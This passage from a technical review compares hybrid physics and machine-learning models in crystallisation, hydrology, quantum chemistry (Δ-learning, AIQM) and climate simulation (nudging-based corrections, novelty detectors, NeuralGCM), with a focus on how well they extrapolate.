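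A held-out batch may also have temperatures and concentrations within the range of the other six. The models probably extrapolated only a short distance beyond their training range. The ranking could change farther out, because the networks used tanh units and a linear factor can turn negative.

These were coupled runs, but no optimiser had chosen the operating conditions.

The linear correction brought a modest practical gain in estimating when crystals would appear, which happened 45 to 90 minutes after the starting point. Villumsen and colleagues made these estimates from the predicted trajectories, with a typical error of 6.7 minutes using the correction and 8.6 using the prior model alone. For one batch, which crystallised late and at a lower temperature than the others, the estimate was off by more than 10 minutes. They attribute this to the rule that converts concentration into a crystallisation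 time, which the correction does not change.

Adding more physics did not help either. When the prior model used published vapour-pressure values for citric acid solutions instead of values for pure water, its loss on withheld batches was slightly worse, at 3.42, and its training loss was much worse, at 4.82.

### Why the results differ

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no clear advantage for hybrids over LSTMs, but Bohl and colleagues did. Both teams used Feng's hybrid design, so the design can't explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from what they compared. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues looked at errors in the withheld regime, while Bohl and colleagues emphasised how much accuracy each model lost between the training conditions and the withheld ones. In overall accuracy in the warmest years, Bohl's hybrid only matched the LSTM on one score and did worse on the other.

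In both studies, the LSTM performed best close to the training data, and its advantage shrank with distance. The advantage disappeared for floods beyond the 25-year level, and the hybrid overtook the LSTM for high flows under warming. Distance explains this pattern, but not why the LSTM kept its advantage in snowy catchments at every level of warming.

How well the hybrid extrapolated depended on the quality of its prior model, HBV. The hybrid did well where HBV's structure was right about something the training data could not show, such as the lack of an upper limit on floods. It did worse than the LSTM in dry catchments, where rain runs off the surface faster than HBV's buckets allow, and in snowy ones, where HBV's melting rule is crude. An additive residual might have corrected some of these errors, for instance by adding the water that the gauges missed. But the model would then no longer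 conserve water, and the residual would also have to extrapolate.

In the crystalliser, the linear and neural corrections used the same prior model and the same withheld batches, so the gap between them comes from the flexibility of the correction and the small number of batches, not from the prior model or the distance from the training data. Villumsen and colleagues attribute the failures to having too little data for the amount of variation between batches. A network trained on hundreds of catchments has many examples of how rivers differ, while six batches give very few examples of how batches differ. Counting individual readings would hide this shortage, because hundreds of readings from one batch still describe only one way of running the tank.

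The position of the learned part in the model also matters. The polynomials inside the crystalliser's formulas had seven times the loss of the linear correction, which Villumsen and colleagues attribute to nonlinear relations that magnify small fitting errors. HBV's parameters are also inside the equations, but the designers restricted them to fixed ranges. When the crystalliser team kept the original evaporation formula and learned only the heat input, the error fell to about that of the neural correction.

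## Learned corrections to approximate quantum chemistry

Chemists can calculate new data, unlike hydrologists, who have to wait for a great flood before they can test a model on one. Chemists know the equations that govern the electrons in a molecule, but they are limited by the computation needed to solve those equations accurately.

The usual standard for ordinary molecules is CCSD(T), a coupled-cluster method that calculates in detail how the electrons avoid one another. Its computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. Density functional theory (DFT) is much faster because it works mainly with the overall density of electrons, but it has to approximate part of the energy. Semi-empirical methods are faster still because they leave out much of the calculation and make up for it with numbers fitted to data.

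Chemists aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), a threshold they call chemical accuracy. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five.

Δ-learning (delta-learning) combines the two kinds of method:

E_expensive ≈ E_cheap + Δ

The chemist runs the fast method on every molecule and the slow one on a sample, then trains a model to predict the difference Δ between their results. This is the additive form, with the fast method as a frozen prior model.

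### The 2015 experiments

Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, gave the method its name and tested it on thousands of molecules. Their correction is

Δ(R) = Σ αᵢ·exp(−|R − Rᵢ|/σ)

where R is a list of numbers describing the molecule's atoms and the distances between them, Rᵢ is the same list for training molecule i, and the weights αᵢ come from the fit. If a molecule resembles none of the training examples, every exponential is close to zero and only the fallback remains.

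Their main test used 6,095 molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂, which contain the same atoms joined in different ways. The target was the enthalpy of atomisation, roughly the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms, as calculated by G4MP2, a computationally demanding composite method. They tried three prior models, the semi-empirical PM7 and two versions of DFT (PBE and B3LYP). The table gives the mean absolute error in kcal/mol on the molecules left out of training.

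| Training molecules | PM7 | PBE | B3LYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior model alone) | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In a parallel test on potential energies, all the corrected models beat a model that learned the energy directly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried calibrating PM7 by refitting its parameters on up to 128 of the molecules before learning the correction. This helped when training data were scarce but gave no advantage beyond 1,000 training molecules.

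A smaller error in the prior model did not always make the correction easier to learn. In a separate test on the energies of molecules' outermost electrons, a semi-empirical method was off by 0.78 electronvolts and a DFT method by more than 2. Corrections trained on 1,000 molecules reduced the semi-empirical error to 0.23 and the DFT error to less than 0.1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the DFT method's error, though larger, varies more smoothly from one molecule to the next. The hump and the wave in Tuo and Wu's example differed in the same way. *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space*, a 2015 review, accordingly states that Δ-learning assumes the faster method and the more accurate one rank molecules similarly.

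These tests drew training and test molecules at random from one collection, so they mostly measured interpolation. A harder test used new molecules made by flipping parts of the old ones into their mirror images, which changes the shape but not the bonds. With B3LYP as the prior model and 1,000 training molecules, the error was 0.8 kcal/mol, hardly more than before. With PM7 and 5,000 training molecules, it was 3.5 kcal/mol, about twice the figure in the table. PM7 left a larger error to correct, and its correction transferred less well.

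The correction sometimes made the approximate method less accurate. Among the ten flipped molecules closest in energy to the most stable one, it raised B3LYP's error for one molecule from 0.3 to 0.5 kcal/mol. In *Electronic Spectra from TDDFT and Machine Learning in Chemical Space* (2015), a correction trained on 1,000 molecules reduced the errors for all the listed outliers except the worst, and one trained on 5,000 reduced that error too. Large errors can also remain after correction. PM7's error for one molecule in a set of 134,000 was 86 kcal/mol relative to B3LYP, and a correction trained on 10,000 others still left an error of 58 kcal/mol.

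Δ-learning does not always beat direct learning. *Enhancing molecular dynamics with equivariant machine-learned densities* (2026) compared the two on ethanol, ethanethiol and resorcinol, with about 1,000 geometries of each. The prior model was just the sum of the electron densities of isolated atoms, so the correction had to account for all the bonding. In some cases Δ-learning had a somewhat higher energy error than direct learning, although both errors were far below 1 kcal/mol.

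### Larger molecules

Methods that need a lot of computation are hardest to run on large molecules, so chemists usually train on small ones and hope that the correction carries over. In *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on molecules of up to 24 atoms and tested on chains of sulphur-containing rings with up to 58 atoms. One property they predicted was polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. Electrons can move along the whole length of these chains, so polarisability grows faster than the number of atoms.

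They compared two places to put the correction, using the same cheap DFT method, BP86, as the prior model:

- One network corrected the polarisability itself, by pooling contributions from individual atoms. On a five-ring chain of 37 atoms it was off by 21 per cent, and its predictions drifted back towards BP86's as the chains grew.
- The other corrected the Hamiltonian, the matrix from which the program works out how electrons spread over the molecule. The program then solved the corrected equations for the whole chain. Its error stayed within 4.3 per cent up to the same length.

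This could have happened even if the first network's correction did not fade. The correction is a sum over atoms, so it can grow only in proportion to their number, while the discrepancy grew faster. If the discrepancy grew as the 1.6th power of length, for instance, a correction that was complete at 24 atoms would be only about 59 per cent of the size needed at 58. The second network also makes local corrections, but the equations combine them over the full chain.

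The final model by He and colleagues used a better prior model, B3LYP, and stayed within 1.3 per cent of coupled cluster up to 44 atoms. It continued the trend from 44 to 58 atoms, but they had no coupled-cluster values to check it against in that range. They conclude that the architecture, not the training data, determines whether such a model extrapolates. The comparison on BP86 supports this only for polarisability in one family of chains.

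*Artificial intelligence-enhanced quantum chemical method with broad applicability* (Zheng, Zubatyuk and colleagues, 2021) introduced AIQM1, an earlier method that shows what a prior model can add for large molecules. AIQM1 adds neural networks and a formula for weak long-range attraction to a semi-empirical method. The networks were trained on molecules with at most eight non-hydrogen atoms, and they take as input only each atom's surroundings within a few ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

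Zheng and colleagues tested AIQM1 on C₆₀, a cage of sixty carbon atoms with two kinds of bond. ANI-1ccx, a similar network without a semi-empirical model, predicted the same length for every bond, 1.451 ångströms. AIQM1 predicted 1.393 and 1.467 ångströms, within the range of the experiments. Its semi-empirical part accounts for electrons across the whole cage, which the network can't do.

### Charged molecules and new elements

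AIQM1's neural networks were trained only on neutral molecules, and their correction depends on the positions of the atoms but not on the charge. This limits how much they can improve a calculated ionisation energy, the difference in energy between a molecule and the same molecule with an electron removed. If the atoms don't move, the correction is the same for both and cancels.

The tests fit this. For ionisation energies the mean error fell only from 10.2 to 8.8 kcal/mol, and for the energy of gaining an electron it stayed at about 14. For proton affinities, where an atom is added and the correction does change, it fell from 16.6 to 10.5. Much of the remaining error came from hydrogen (H₂), the simplest molecule, whose predicted proton affinity was 35.4 kcal/mol too low. Zheng and colleagues trace another of AIQM1's errors on H₂ to the molecule's absence from the training data.

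New elements are a stricter limit. AIQM1 covers only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, because its networks have no parameters for anything else. XACS's *AIQM2* documentation gives the same limit for its successor. The semi-empirical part could still run on a molecule containing sulphur, but the chemist would have to use it uncorrected or combine methods for different parts of the molecule. He et al. cover nine elements by training on all nine. Their accuracy held up for fluorine and silicon, which appear in fewer than a tenth of their molecules, but both were in the training data, so this doesn't test accuracy on unseen elements.

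### Stretched bonds and reaction barriers

A reaction's energy barrier is the height of its transition state, the highest point on the easiest path from starting materials to products. In the transition state, bonds are stretched or half-formed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that stretching a bond can cause severe errors even in methods that describe the stable molecule well.

GFN2-xTB, for example, is a popular semi-empirical method but would be a poor fallback for reactions. *Anticipating the Selectivity of Intramolecular Cyclization Reaction Pathways with Neural Network Potentials* (2025) reports that its barriers were off by 11.2 kcal/mol on average, compared with 2.9 for AIMNet2-rxn, a network that needs no semi-empirical calculation. Both averages exclude two outliers. The comparison favours the network because errors were measured against the DFT method it had learned to imitate,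 but GFN2-xTB's error is still large.

*Benchmark of general-purpose machine learning-based quantum mechanical method AIQM1 on reaction barrier heights* (2023) covered about 24,000 reactions. AIQM1's accuracy on barrier heights ranged from excellent for rotations about a bond to poor for pericyclic reactions, in which several bonds form and break around a ring. It clearly beat its own prior model and ANI-1ccx, but its overall accuracy was similar to that of semi-empirical methods.

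*AIQM2* (Chen and Dral, 2025) then replaced the prior model with GFN2-xTB. On a standard set of barrier tests, the weighted average error fell from 5.45 to 2.24 kcal/mol. The new version learned from the same two collections of molecules with nearly the same network design, so much of the gain probably came from the change of prior model. That is surprising given GFN2-xTB's own errors on barriers, but those errors may be easier to learn, as the DFT method's were in 2015.

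Chen and Dral also simulated a pericyclic reaction that can lead to either of two products. Energies in the table are in kcal/mol relative to the starting materials. The number after ± is the standard deviation across AIQM2's eight networks.

| | Coupled cluster | AIQM2 | B3LYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transition state | 19.1 | 19.0 ± 1.7 | 16.6 |
| Transition state between the products | 16.9 | 15.3 ± 1.8 | 16.6 |
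| Minor product | −18.5 | −16.4 ± 2.5 | −7.0 |
| Major product | −13.3 | −11.9 ± 1.8 | −1.5 |

GFN2-xTB alone was off by more than 25 kcal/mol for the products and failed to find the second transition state. The correction removed most of the error, which it could do only because it had not shrunk to zero.

Chen and Dral treat a prediction as reliable if the networks' standard deviation is below 0.36. The standard deviations for the four energies here are all about five to seven times that. The warning was justified, since three of the four energies were off by more than 1 kcal/mol, though none was off by more than its standard deviation.

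One thousand reactions simulated overnight with AIQM2 gave the two products in a ratio of 1 to 52, whereas an earlier B3LYP study had found 1 to 10. The AIQM2 paper presents this as a revision of the earlier result. The revision is plausible because AIQM2's energies are better than B3LYP's in three of the four rows, but nobody has checked the ratio by running the same simulations with coupled cluster.

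It is less clear than it was in 2021 whether a semi-empirical prior model is worth the extra computation for reactions. In one set of searches in *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026), uncorrected GFN2-xTB found the right transition state 55.6 per cent of the time. The success rates for AIMNet2 and eSEN, two networks that don't use a semi-empirical calculation, were 44.4 and 77.8 per cent, though AIMNet2 does add physical formulas for long-range forces.

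### A repulsive energy that keeps atoms apart

Some learned models use a much cruder prior model to keep a simulation away from configurations where the network has no training data. Such priors are common in coarse-grained simulations, which save time by replacing groups of atoms with single beads. The network learns the forces between beads from a detailed simulation of the atoms.

That simulation never contains two overlapping beads, because real atoms repel each other strongly at short range. The network therefore has no examples of overlap. *Deep Coarse-grained Potentials via Relative Entropy Minimization* (2022) warns that it can easily predict attraction there, which would pull the beads into each other. The remedy is to add a simple repulsive energy to the network's output. *TorchMD* (2020) uses

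V(r) = 4ε/r⁶ + V₀

where r is the distance between two beads, ε sets the strength and V₀ is a constant. The program subtracts the forces due to this and similar terms from the training forces, trains the network on what remains, and adds them back in the simulation. This is Δ-learning again, with a prior model that knows almost no chemistry.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference a repulsion term can make. Suppose the training data include no beads closer than 4 ångströms, and below that distance the network wrongly lowers the energy by 1 kcal/mol for each ångström that two beads move closer. At room temperature, the beads are then about 29 times as likely to be found at a given point 2 ångströms apart as at one 4 ångströms apart. If we add a repulsion that grows as 1/r⁶, from 0.1 kcal/mol at 4 ångströms to 6.4 kcal/mol at 2 ångströms, the point at 2 ångströms becomes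 about 1,400 times less likely than the one at 4.

The repulsion is added to the network's prediction, so outside the training range it has to outgrow the network's error. In this example, a false attraction of more than about 3.2 kcal/mol per ångström would make 2 ångströms the likelier distance again. A steep formula such as 1/r⁶ will eventually outgrow a prediction that continues in a straight line, but the beads may already be too close by then.

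For a model of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used for testing, *Machine Learning of coarse-grained Molecular Dynamics Force Fields* (2018) split the energy of each simulated state into the network's contribution and the prior energy. The network supplied the overall shape of the energy landscape, and the prior energy acted mostly at the edges of the regions the simulation visited. This agrees with the prior's intended role, but the split does not measure how often simulations would fail without the prior.

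In later models, the training data determines where a repulsion term applies. *Graph neural network coarse-grain force field for the molecular crystal RDX* (2024), which models an explosive, applies repulsion between molecules only below 2.5 ångströms, where the training set has too few examples. For models that represent every atom, *TorchMD-Net 2.0* (2024) provides a standard formula for the repulsion between nuclei that needs only their atomic numbers.

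A repulsive energy can be far from accurate and still keep atoms from overlapping. It must be very high where they overlap, but its exact value there hardly matters if the simulation never reaches those arrangements. The straight line in the simple machine had to be more accurate, because the engineer wanted to know the output at an effort of 20.

### Why chemistry is a favourable case

A fast, approximate quantum method already satisfies many rules that a correction would otherwise have to learn. Its energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates or when two identical atoms swap places, and it responds to added charge. Modern networks also have the first two properties built in, so what the quantum method adds is its treatment of charge and of electronic effects that extend across a whole molecule. The results for C₆₀ bonds and long chains both depended on this treatment. Satisfying these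 rules does not make the method accurate, as GFN2-xTB's errors on barriers show.

Chemists can also get new labels where a model is weak, which hydrologists cannot do for hundred-year floods. *Improved accuracy and transferability of molecular-orbital-based machine learning* (2020) describes a model that learns the part of the energy missing from a faster calculation. It was trained on 50 geometries of ethane and 20 of propane, then tested on butane, the next larger molecule in the series. The model was a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Adding the single butane geometry with the highest uncertainty to the training set cut the error by about two-thirds.

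This advantage shrinks as molecules grow. Each polarisability requires several coupled-cluster calculations. For the 44-atom chain, one of these took 5.7 hours, and He and colleagues stopped at that length. New labels therefore become impractical to compute for the larger molecules to which the model has to extrapolate.

The labels also carry the errors of the theory that produced them. For chains of five rings, the model by He and colleagues reproduced its target for the energy at which the chains absorb light to within 3.4 per cent. But the target is about 1 electronvolt above the measured values, partly because the calculations that produced it used too limited a description of the outer electrons. A network trained on more labels of the same kind would learn the same error.

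## Corrections fed back into running climate and turbulence simulations

In most of the chemistry tests, an error for one molecule had no effect on the prediction for the next. A climate simulation advances the atmosphere in steps of a few minutes, and the network's output at each step feeds into the next, so its errors can build up.

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air, often 50 to 200 kilometres wide, and each column into several dozen levels. Thunderstorms and steep mountains are smaller than a column, so the model estimates their average effect with formulas called parameterisations. Models with columns about 3 kilometres wide can simulate storms directly, but they need too much computation to run for more than a year or two. Researchers therefore use short runs of a fine model to train a correction for a coarse one.

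### Learning a correction by nudging

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence developed the method described here with American government laboratories. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, used it to make a model with 200-kilometre columns behave more like one with 3-kilometre columns:

1. Run the fine model for a year and average its output onto the coarse grid.
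2. Run the coarse model over the same year, and at every step pull its temperature, humidity and winds towards the averaged fine values. This is called nudging. The pull is −(a − ā)/τ, where a is the coarse model's value, ā is the fine model's value and τ is three hours.
3. Record each pull together with the state of the column at that moment.
4. Train a network to predict the pulls on temperature and humidity from the column's own temperature and humidity, its latitude, the height of the ground and the angle of the sun.
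5. Run the coarse model freely, without the fine data, and add the predicted pull at every step.

The pull estimates the error in the coarse model's rate of change. Suppose the coarse model cools a layer of air 0.2 degrees an hour too fast. The nudged layer cools until it is 0.6 degrees colder than in the fine model. With a three-hour time constant, the pull is then 0.6/3 = 0.2 degrees an hour, which balances the excess cooling. The corrected model therefore adds the learned pull, g(x), to the coarse model's own rate of change, f(x). The estimate is less reliable for processes that change faster than the time constant.

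Kwa and colleagues trained another network to predict the sunlight and heat radiation reaching the ground, which the coarse model gets wrong because it makes too few clouds.

All the training inputs come from a run that nudging kept close to the fine-resolution model. The free run has no nudging, so the network may soon receive atmospheric columns unlike any in its training data.

### How a small error grows

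A single layer of air is enough to show the danger. Let x be the layer's temperature error in degrees. Suppose that the coarse model's physics removes a tenth of this error each day and that the correction adds 0.2 degrees a day too much heat:

dx/dt = 0.2 − 0.1x

The temperature error would settle at 2 degrees. But suppose the training data cover errors only up to 1.5 degrees, and each further degree of error adds 0.3 degrees a day to the correction's mistake, as it might if the network extrapolated linearly. The layer's error leaves the training range after about 14 days. The mistake then grows faster than the physics can damp it, and the temperature error passes 10 degrees about 18 days later.

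If the correction had added only 0.1 degrees a day too much, the error would have settled at 1 degree and stayed within the training range. An offline test would hardly distinguish these two corrections, because over three hours their effects differ by about 0.01 degrees.

The Allen Institute's group saw this kind of drift in a long simulation in 2022. Air high in the troposphere, the layer of the atmosphere where weather occurs, slowly cooled. Once it was colder than anything in the training data, the network's heating rate jumped in size and the drift spread down towards the ground. Feedback alone led the simulation to the network's errors, without an optimiser selecting for them.

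The group stopped the drift by removing the top 25 of the 79 levels from the network's inputs and tapering its corrections towards zero at those levels. Conditions high up often coincide with heavy rain lower down without causing it, and a network can learn to treat them as a cause. With both changes, the group ran a total of 36 simulated years without a crash or drift. The taper makes the model fall back towards its uncorrected physics at those heights, where the corrections had done more harm than good.

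### What the corrections improved in 2022

For these stabilised runs, the group trained one set of networks on four climates, with sea surface temperatures 4 degrees below today's, equal to today's, and 4 and 8 degrees above today's. The fine model's columns were 25 kilometres wide. In five-year coupled runs, the correction reduced the error in the pattern of rainfall over land by 8 to 28 per cent, depending on the climate, and the error in land surface temperature by 19 to 25 per cent. Rainfall over the oceans did not improve.

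The training data included all four climates, so the study shows that one correction can work for several known climates but does not test extrapolation to a new one. The correction improved the simulation of each climate, but it generally did not improve on the coarse model's simulated differences between climates, which people largely use climate models to predict.

Kwa and colleagues had a better reference, the 3-kilometre model, but only for today's climate. Their year-long corrected runs reduced the error in land surface temperature by 6 to 25 per cent and in land rainfall by 9 to 25 per cent, across networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These runs covered the same year as the training data, so they tested the effect of feedback without any change of climate. One network also ran stably for five years.

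Other parts of the simulation got worse. The air column over the tropical rain belts became too dry, by as much as 10 millimetres of water. The Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, weakened. Heavy tropical rain, which the coarse model produces too often, became too rare. Kwa and colleagues describe the new errors as comparable in size to the old ones, so the simulated climate as a whole was not necessarily closer to the fine model, despite the improvements in temperature and rainfall.

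They also capped the network's correction at 0.002 degrees of heating or cooling a second in any layer (7.2 degrees an hour), about three times the largest rate in the training data. The cap rules out absurd outputs, but a layer heated or cooled at a small fraction of the cap could still drift far from the training data.

Adding a correction for the winds made the model unstable. Temperature errors grew quickly within seven days, and the simulation eventually failed.

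### Offline scores and coupled performance

Offline, the networks in the four-climate study explained only 20 to 30 per cent of the variance in the pulls, even at the latitudes and heights where they did best. The coupled runs still improved. The pull on a single column is noisy from one moment to the next, and a network that misses the noise can still get the average right, which matters more for climate.

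Larger networks scored better offline but did not produce better coupled runs. Four networks with different starting weights had similar offline scores, yet one of them made the land up to 2 degrees too cold in coupled runs. That network made the land too cold in all four climates, so the bias came from the network and not from chance in one simulation.

Kwa and colleagues found the same sensitivity. Their corrected runs consistently improved land temperature from April to September, but in the northern winter, two of the four networks did no better than the coarse model or did worse. They warn that good offline performance does not guarantee a benefit in a coupled run.

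The four-climate group dealt with this by running all four networks for just over a year and extending only the best run. This is a sensible way to choose a network, but the reported improvements may be slightly overstated because the choice was not separate from the final test. The crystalliser team kept the two separate to avoid this problem.

### Switching the correction off in unfamiliar states

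Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tried to make the wind correction usable. They multiplied the correction by a switch:

dx/dt = f(x) + η(x)·g(x)

The novelty detector η returns 1 if the column resembles the training data and 0 if it does not. When it returns 0, the coarse model runs without the learned correction until the column resembles the training data again.

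They compared two detectors. The simpler one accepts a column if its value at every level lies between the lowest and highest training values for that level. The other, a one-class support vector machine, computes the column's similarity, exp(−γ·distance²), to each of a small set of stored training columns and adds up the results. It accepts the column if this total is at least as high as the lowest total for any training column.

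The table gives errors in time-averaged maps relative to the fine model. Temperature is for air about 1.5 kilometres up, and water vapour is the total in the column.

| Run | Columns with correction off | Temperature (K) | Rainfall (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Temperature and humidity corrected | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
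| The same, with similarity detector | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
| Winds corrected too | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| Winds, with limits detector | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| Winds, with similarity detector for temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Winds, with similarity detector for temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

The run with wind corrections and no detector crashed after 38 days, so its errors are averages over those days only. The best run, in the last row, lasted the full year. Its errors were lower than the coarse model's by 27 per cent for temperature, 30 per cent for rainfall and 15 per cent for water vapour.

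The limits detector switched off the temperature correction in almost as many columns as the similarity detector did, but its temperature error was more than three times as large. A column's values can stay within the limits at each of the 79 levels and still form a combination that no real atmosphere has. The error depended on which columns lost the correction, so the number of columns was a poor guide to it.

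The main drawback is that about half the atmosphere received no correction in the best run. The similarity detector is built to accept every training column, so the uncorrected columns had moved outside the range it treats as similar to the training data. The uncorrected share rose quickly at the start and then stayed fairly stable. The earlier single-layer example may explain why. Just inside the edge of the training range, at 1.5 degrees, the faulty correction pushes the layer outwards by 0.05 degrees a day. If the coarse model alone brings it back at 0.15 degrees a day, the layer hovers at the edge with the correction off a quarter of the time.

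The detector also slightly worsened a correction that was already stable. When only temperature and humidity were corrected, it switched off the correction in 2.5 per cent of columns, yet all three errors rose. Sanford and colleagues found that results also depended on the detector's cutoff and were best at a setting between always correcting and never correcting.

All these runs simulated today's climate. In a much warmer climate, many more columns would probably be unlike the training data, so the prediction would increasingly come from the coarse model alone.

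### The same method in another climate model

The results described so far come from one coarse model, FV3GFS. In *Applying corrective machine learning in the E3SM atmosphere model in C++ (EAMxx)* (2026), Donahue, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the US Department of Energy's climate model, with help from the Allen Institute's group. They nudged a version with columns 100 kilometres wide towards one with columns about 3 kilometres wide, again with a time constant of three hours, and included a correction for the winds.

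In a one-year coupled run, the correction reduced the error in heat radiation reaching the ground by 16 per cent and the errors in absorbed sunlight, rainfall and surface pressure by 5 to 10 per cent. But the error rose by 24 per cent for surface temperature and by 43 per cent for total water vapour. Surface temperature had been among the clearest improvements in FV3GFS.

Radiation improved most, perhaps because the network predicted it directly from the fine model's output. The temperature and humidity corrections had the right vertical pattern but were consistently too weak, especially in the tropics. Donahue and colleagues suggest that a partial correction can leave the simulation less internally consistent than no correction.

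They think the prior model is a likely cause. Their coarse version has no parameterisation for deep convection, the tall storm clouds that carry heat and moisture upwards in the tropics. The 3-kilometre version can do without one, but leaving it out causes a large error when the columns are 100 kilometres wide. They had expected the larger error to give the network a clearer signal to learn from, but it also meant the network had more to correct, so any imperfection in the correction did more damage. They had also trained on three-hour averages, whereas the earlier studies used momentary states, and a small side test suggested that their way of matching vertical levels did some harm. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

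Two of the three trained networks crashed the model when their inputs fell outside the training data. With Sanford and colleagues' novelty detector added, all three completed the year. So the detector transferred to the new model better than the accuracy gains did.

### A correction for a climate that has not happened yet

Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so at the same relative humidity, air that is 4 degrees warmer contains about 31 per cent more. A network that takes the amount of vapour as an input will therefore often receive values outside its training range, whereas one that takes relative humidity may not.

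Liu and O'Gorman (*CERA*, 2025) tried to find such stable inputs automatically. They simulated an ocean-covered planet with a control climate and again with the sea surface 4 degrees warmer. Their network predicts the whole effect of small-scale clouds and rain on heat and moisture, so it replaces a parameterisation rather than correcting one.

The network first compresses each column into a few numbers per level, and a second network must be able to rebuild the column from them. During training, a penalty pushes these numbers towards the same distribution for columns from the control climate and the warmer climate. A predictor then learns to turn the numbers into heating and moistening rates, using known rates from the control climate only.

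Liu and O'Gorman measured skill by R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, averaged over five kinds of output. A plain network's R² fell from 0.72 in the control climate to 0.26 in the warmer one. R² fell from 0.72 to 0.46 for a network given relative humidity and a measure of buoyancy, both chosen by experts, and from 0.75 to 0.53 for CERA. When the models also predicted heating by radiation, CERA and the network with expert-chosen inputs did about equally well in the warmer climate.

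Matching the distributions doesn't ensure that the same compressed numbers lead to the same rainfall in both climates. A difference in that relationship may partly explain CERA's remaining loss of skill, which was largest in the lowest part of the tropical atmosphere. CERA reproduced the frequency of the most extreme rain in the warmer climate well but underestimated rain between 40 and 300 millimetres a day. The plain network produced far too much extreme rain.

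These scores are all offline. Liu and O'Gorman leave coupled runs to future work, and the nudging studies give little reason to assume that the ranking would be the same in those runs.

Like expert augmentation, CERA needs a description of the new conditions in advance. A conventional climate model could provide the warmer columns, but any error in them would affect what the network learns to treat as stable.

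### NeuralGCM under warming

NeuralGCM (Kochkov et al., 2024) has been tested in coupled runs under warming. Its prior model is a dynamical core, which solves the equations for large-scale air motion. A network supplies everything else, including the effects of clouds and radiation. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), the network learned from the difference between the core's output and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations.

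NeuralGCM's training simulations covered from 6 hours to 5 days, so the network's errors could feed back into the simulation and be penalised during training. Nudging trains each correction separately. However, NeuralGCM has much weaker physics to fall back on than the coarse models in the nudging studies. If its network's output faded to zero, the simulated air would still move, but nothing would heat it or turn its water vapour into rain.

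In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) raised the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere and compared NeuralGCM's response with that of seven physics-based models. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of two warming levels and 20 one-year simulations at each of four. They regard 3 and 4 degrees as outside the training range because sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year. The table shows the average response per degree of sea warming.

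| | Warming of air near the surface (K) | Increase in rainfall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, +4 K | 1.05 | 3.44 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +2 K | 0.97 | 4.20 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +4 K | 0.75 | 4.08 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +1 K | 1.01 | 3.80 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +4 K | 0.89 | 3.68 |

NeuralGCM's air temperature response was close to that of the physics-based models when the sea warmed slightly, but weaker than theirs when it warmed more. In the 36-year runs, the first 2 degrees of sea warming raised the air temperature by about 1.9 degrees, but the next 2 added only about 1.1. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate how land responds to warming. They also report that Kochkov and colleagues had found reasonable responses at 1 and 2 degrees but not at 4.

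The rainfall figures make NeuralGCM look closer to the physics-based models than it is, because they are calculated per degree of sea warming. Per degree of air warming, NeuralGCM's rainfall rose by about 5.4 per cent in the 36-year runs at 4 degrees, compared with 3.3 per cent for the physics-based models.

The errors were larger higher in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM reproduced the extra warming of the tropical upper troposphere but cooled the air above it far too much. The real stratosphere has cooled while the surface warmed, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. NeuralGCM receives neither as an input, so Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. The LSTM that overstated water loss from warmer rivers made a similar mistake. Errors of this kind can also change the simulated winds. In NeuralGCM, the southern westerly jet moved towards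 the equator by 0.64 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, while in the physics-based models it moved towards the pole by 0.38.

Nobody has observed an ocean 4 degrees warmer, so the reference here is a set of other models. Their agreement makes a response more credible but does not prove it correct.

Many models in this field deliberately leave out carbon dioxide. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains that the models in AIMIP, an organised comparison of learned and hybrid climate models, exclude it over concerns about overfitting. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily throughout the record, so a network could learn to associate it with anything else that has a trend. The AIMIP experiments therefore represent future warming through the sea surface alone.

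AIMIP also includes a test against real measurements. Nearly all the models were trained on data up to 2014 and then simulated 2015 to 2024 from observed sea temperatures. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) reports that NeuralGCM and three purely learned models captured the decade's extra warming better than some other purely learned models, though one of the three had been given data from the first year and a half of the test period. Building in the equations of motion was evidently not necessary to extrapolate to this small amount of extra warming.

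### Corrections to turbulence closures

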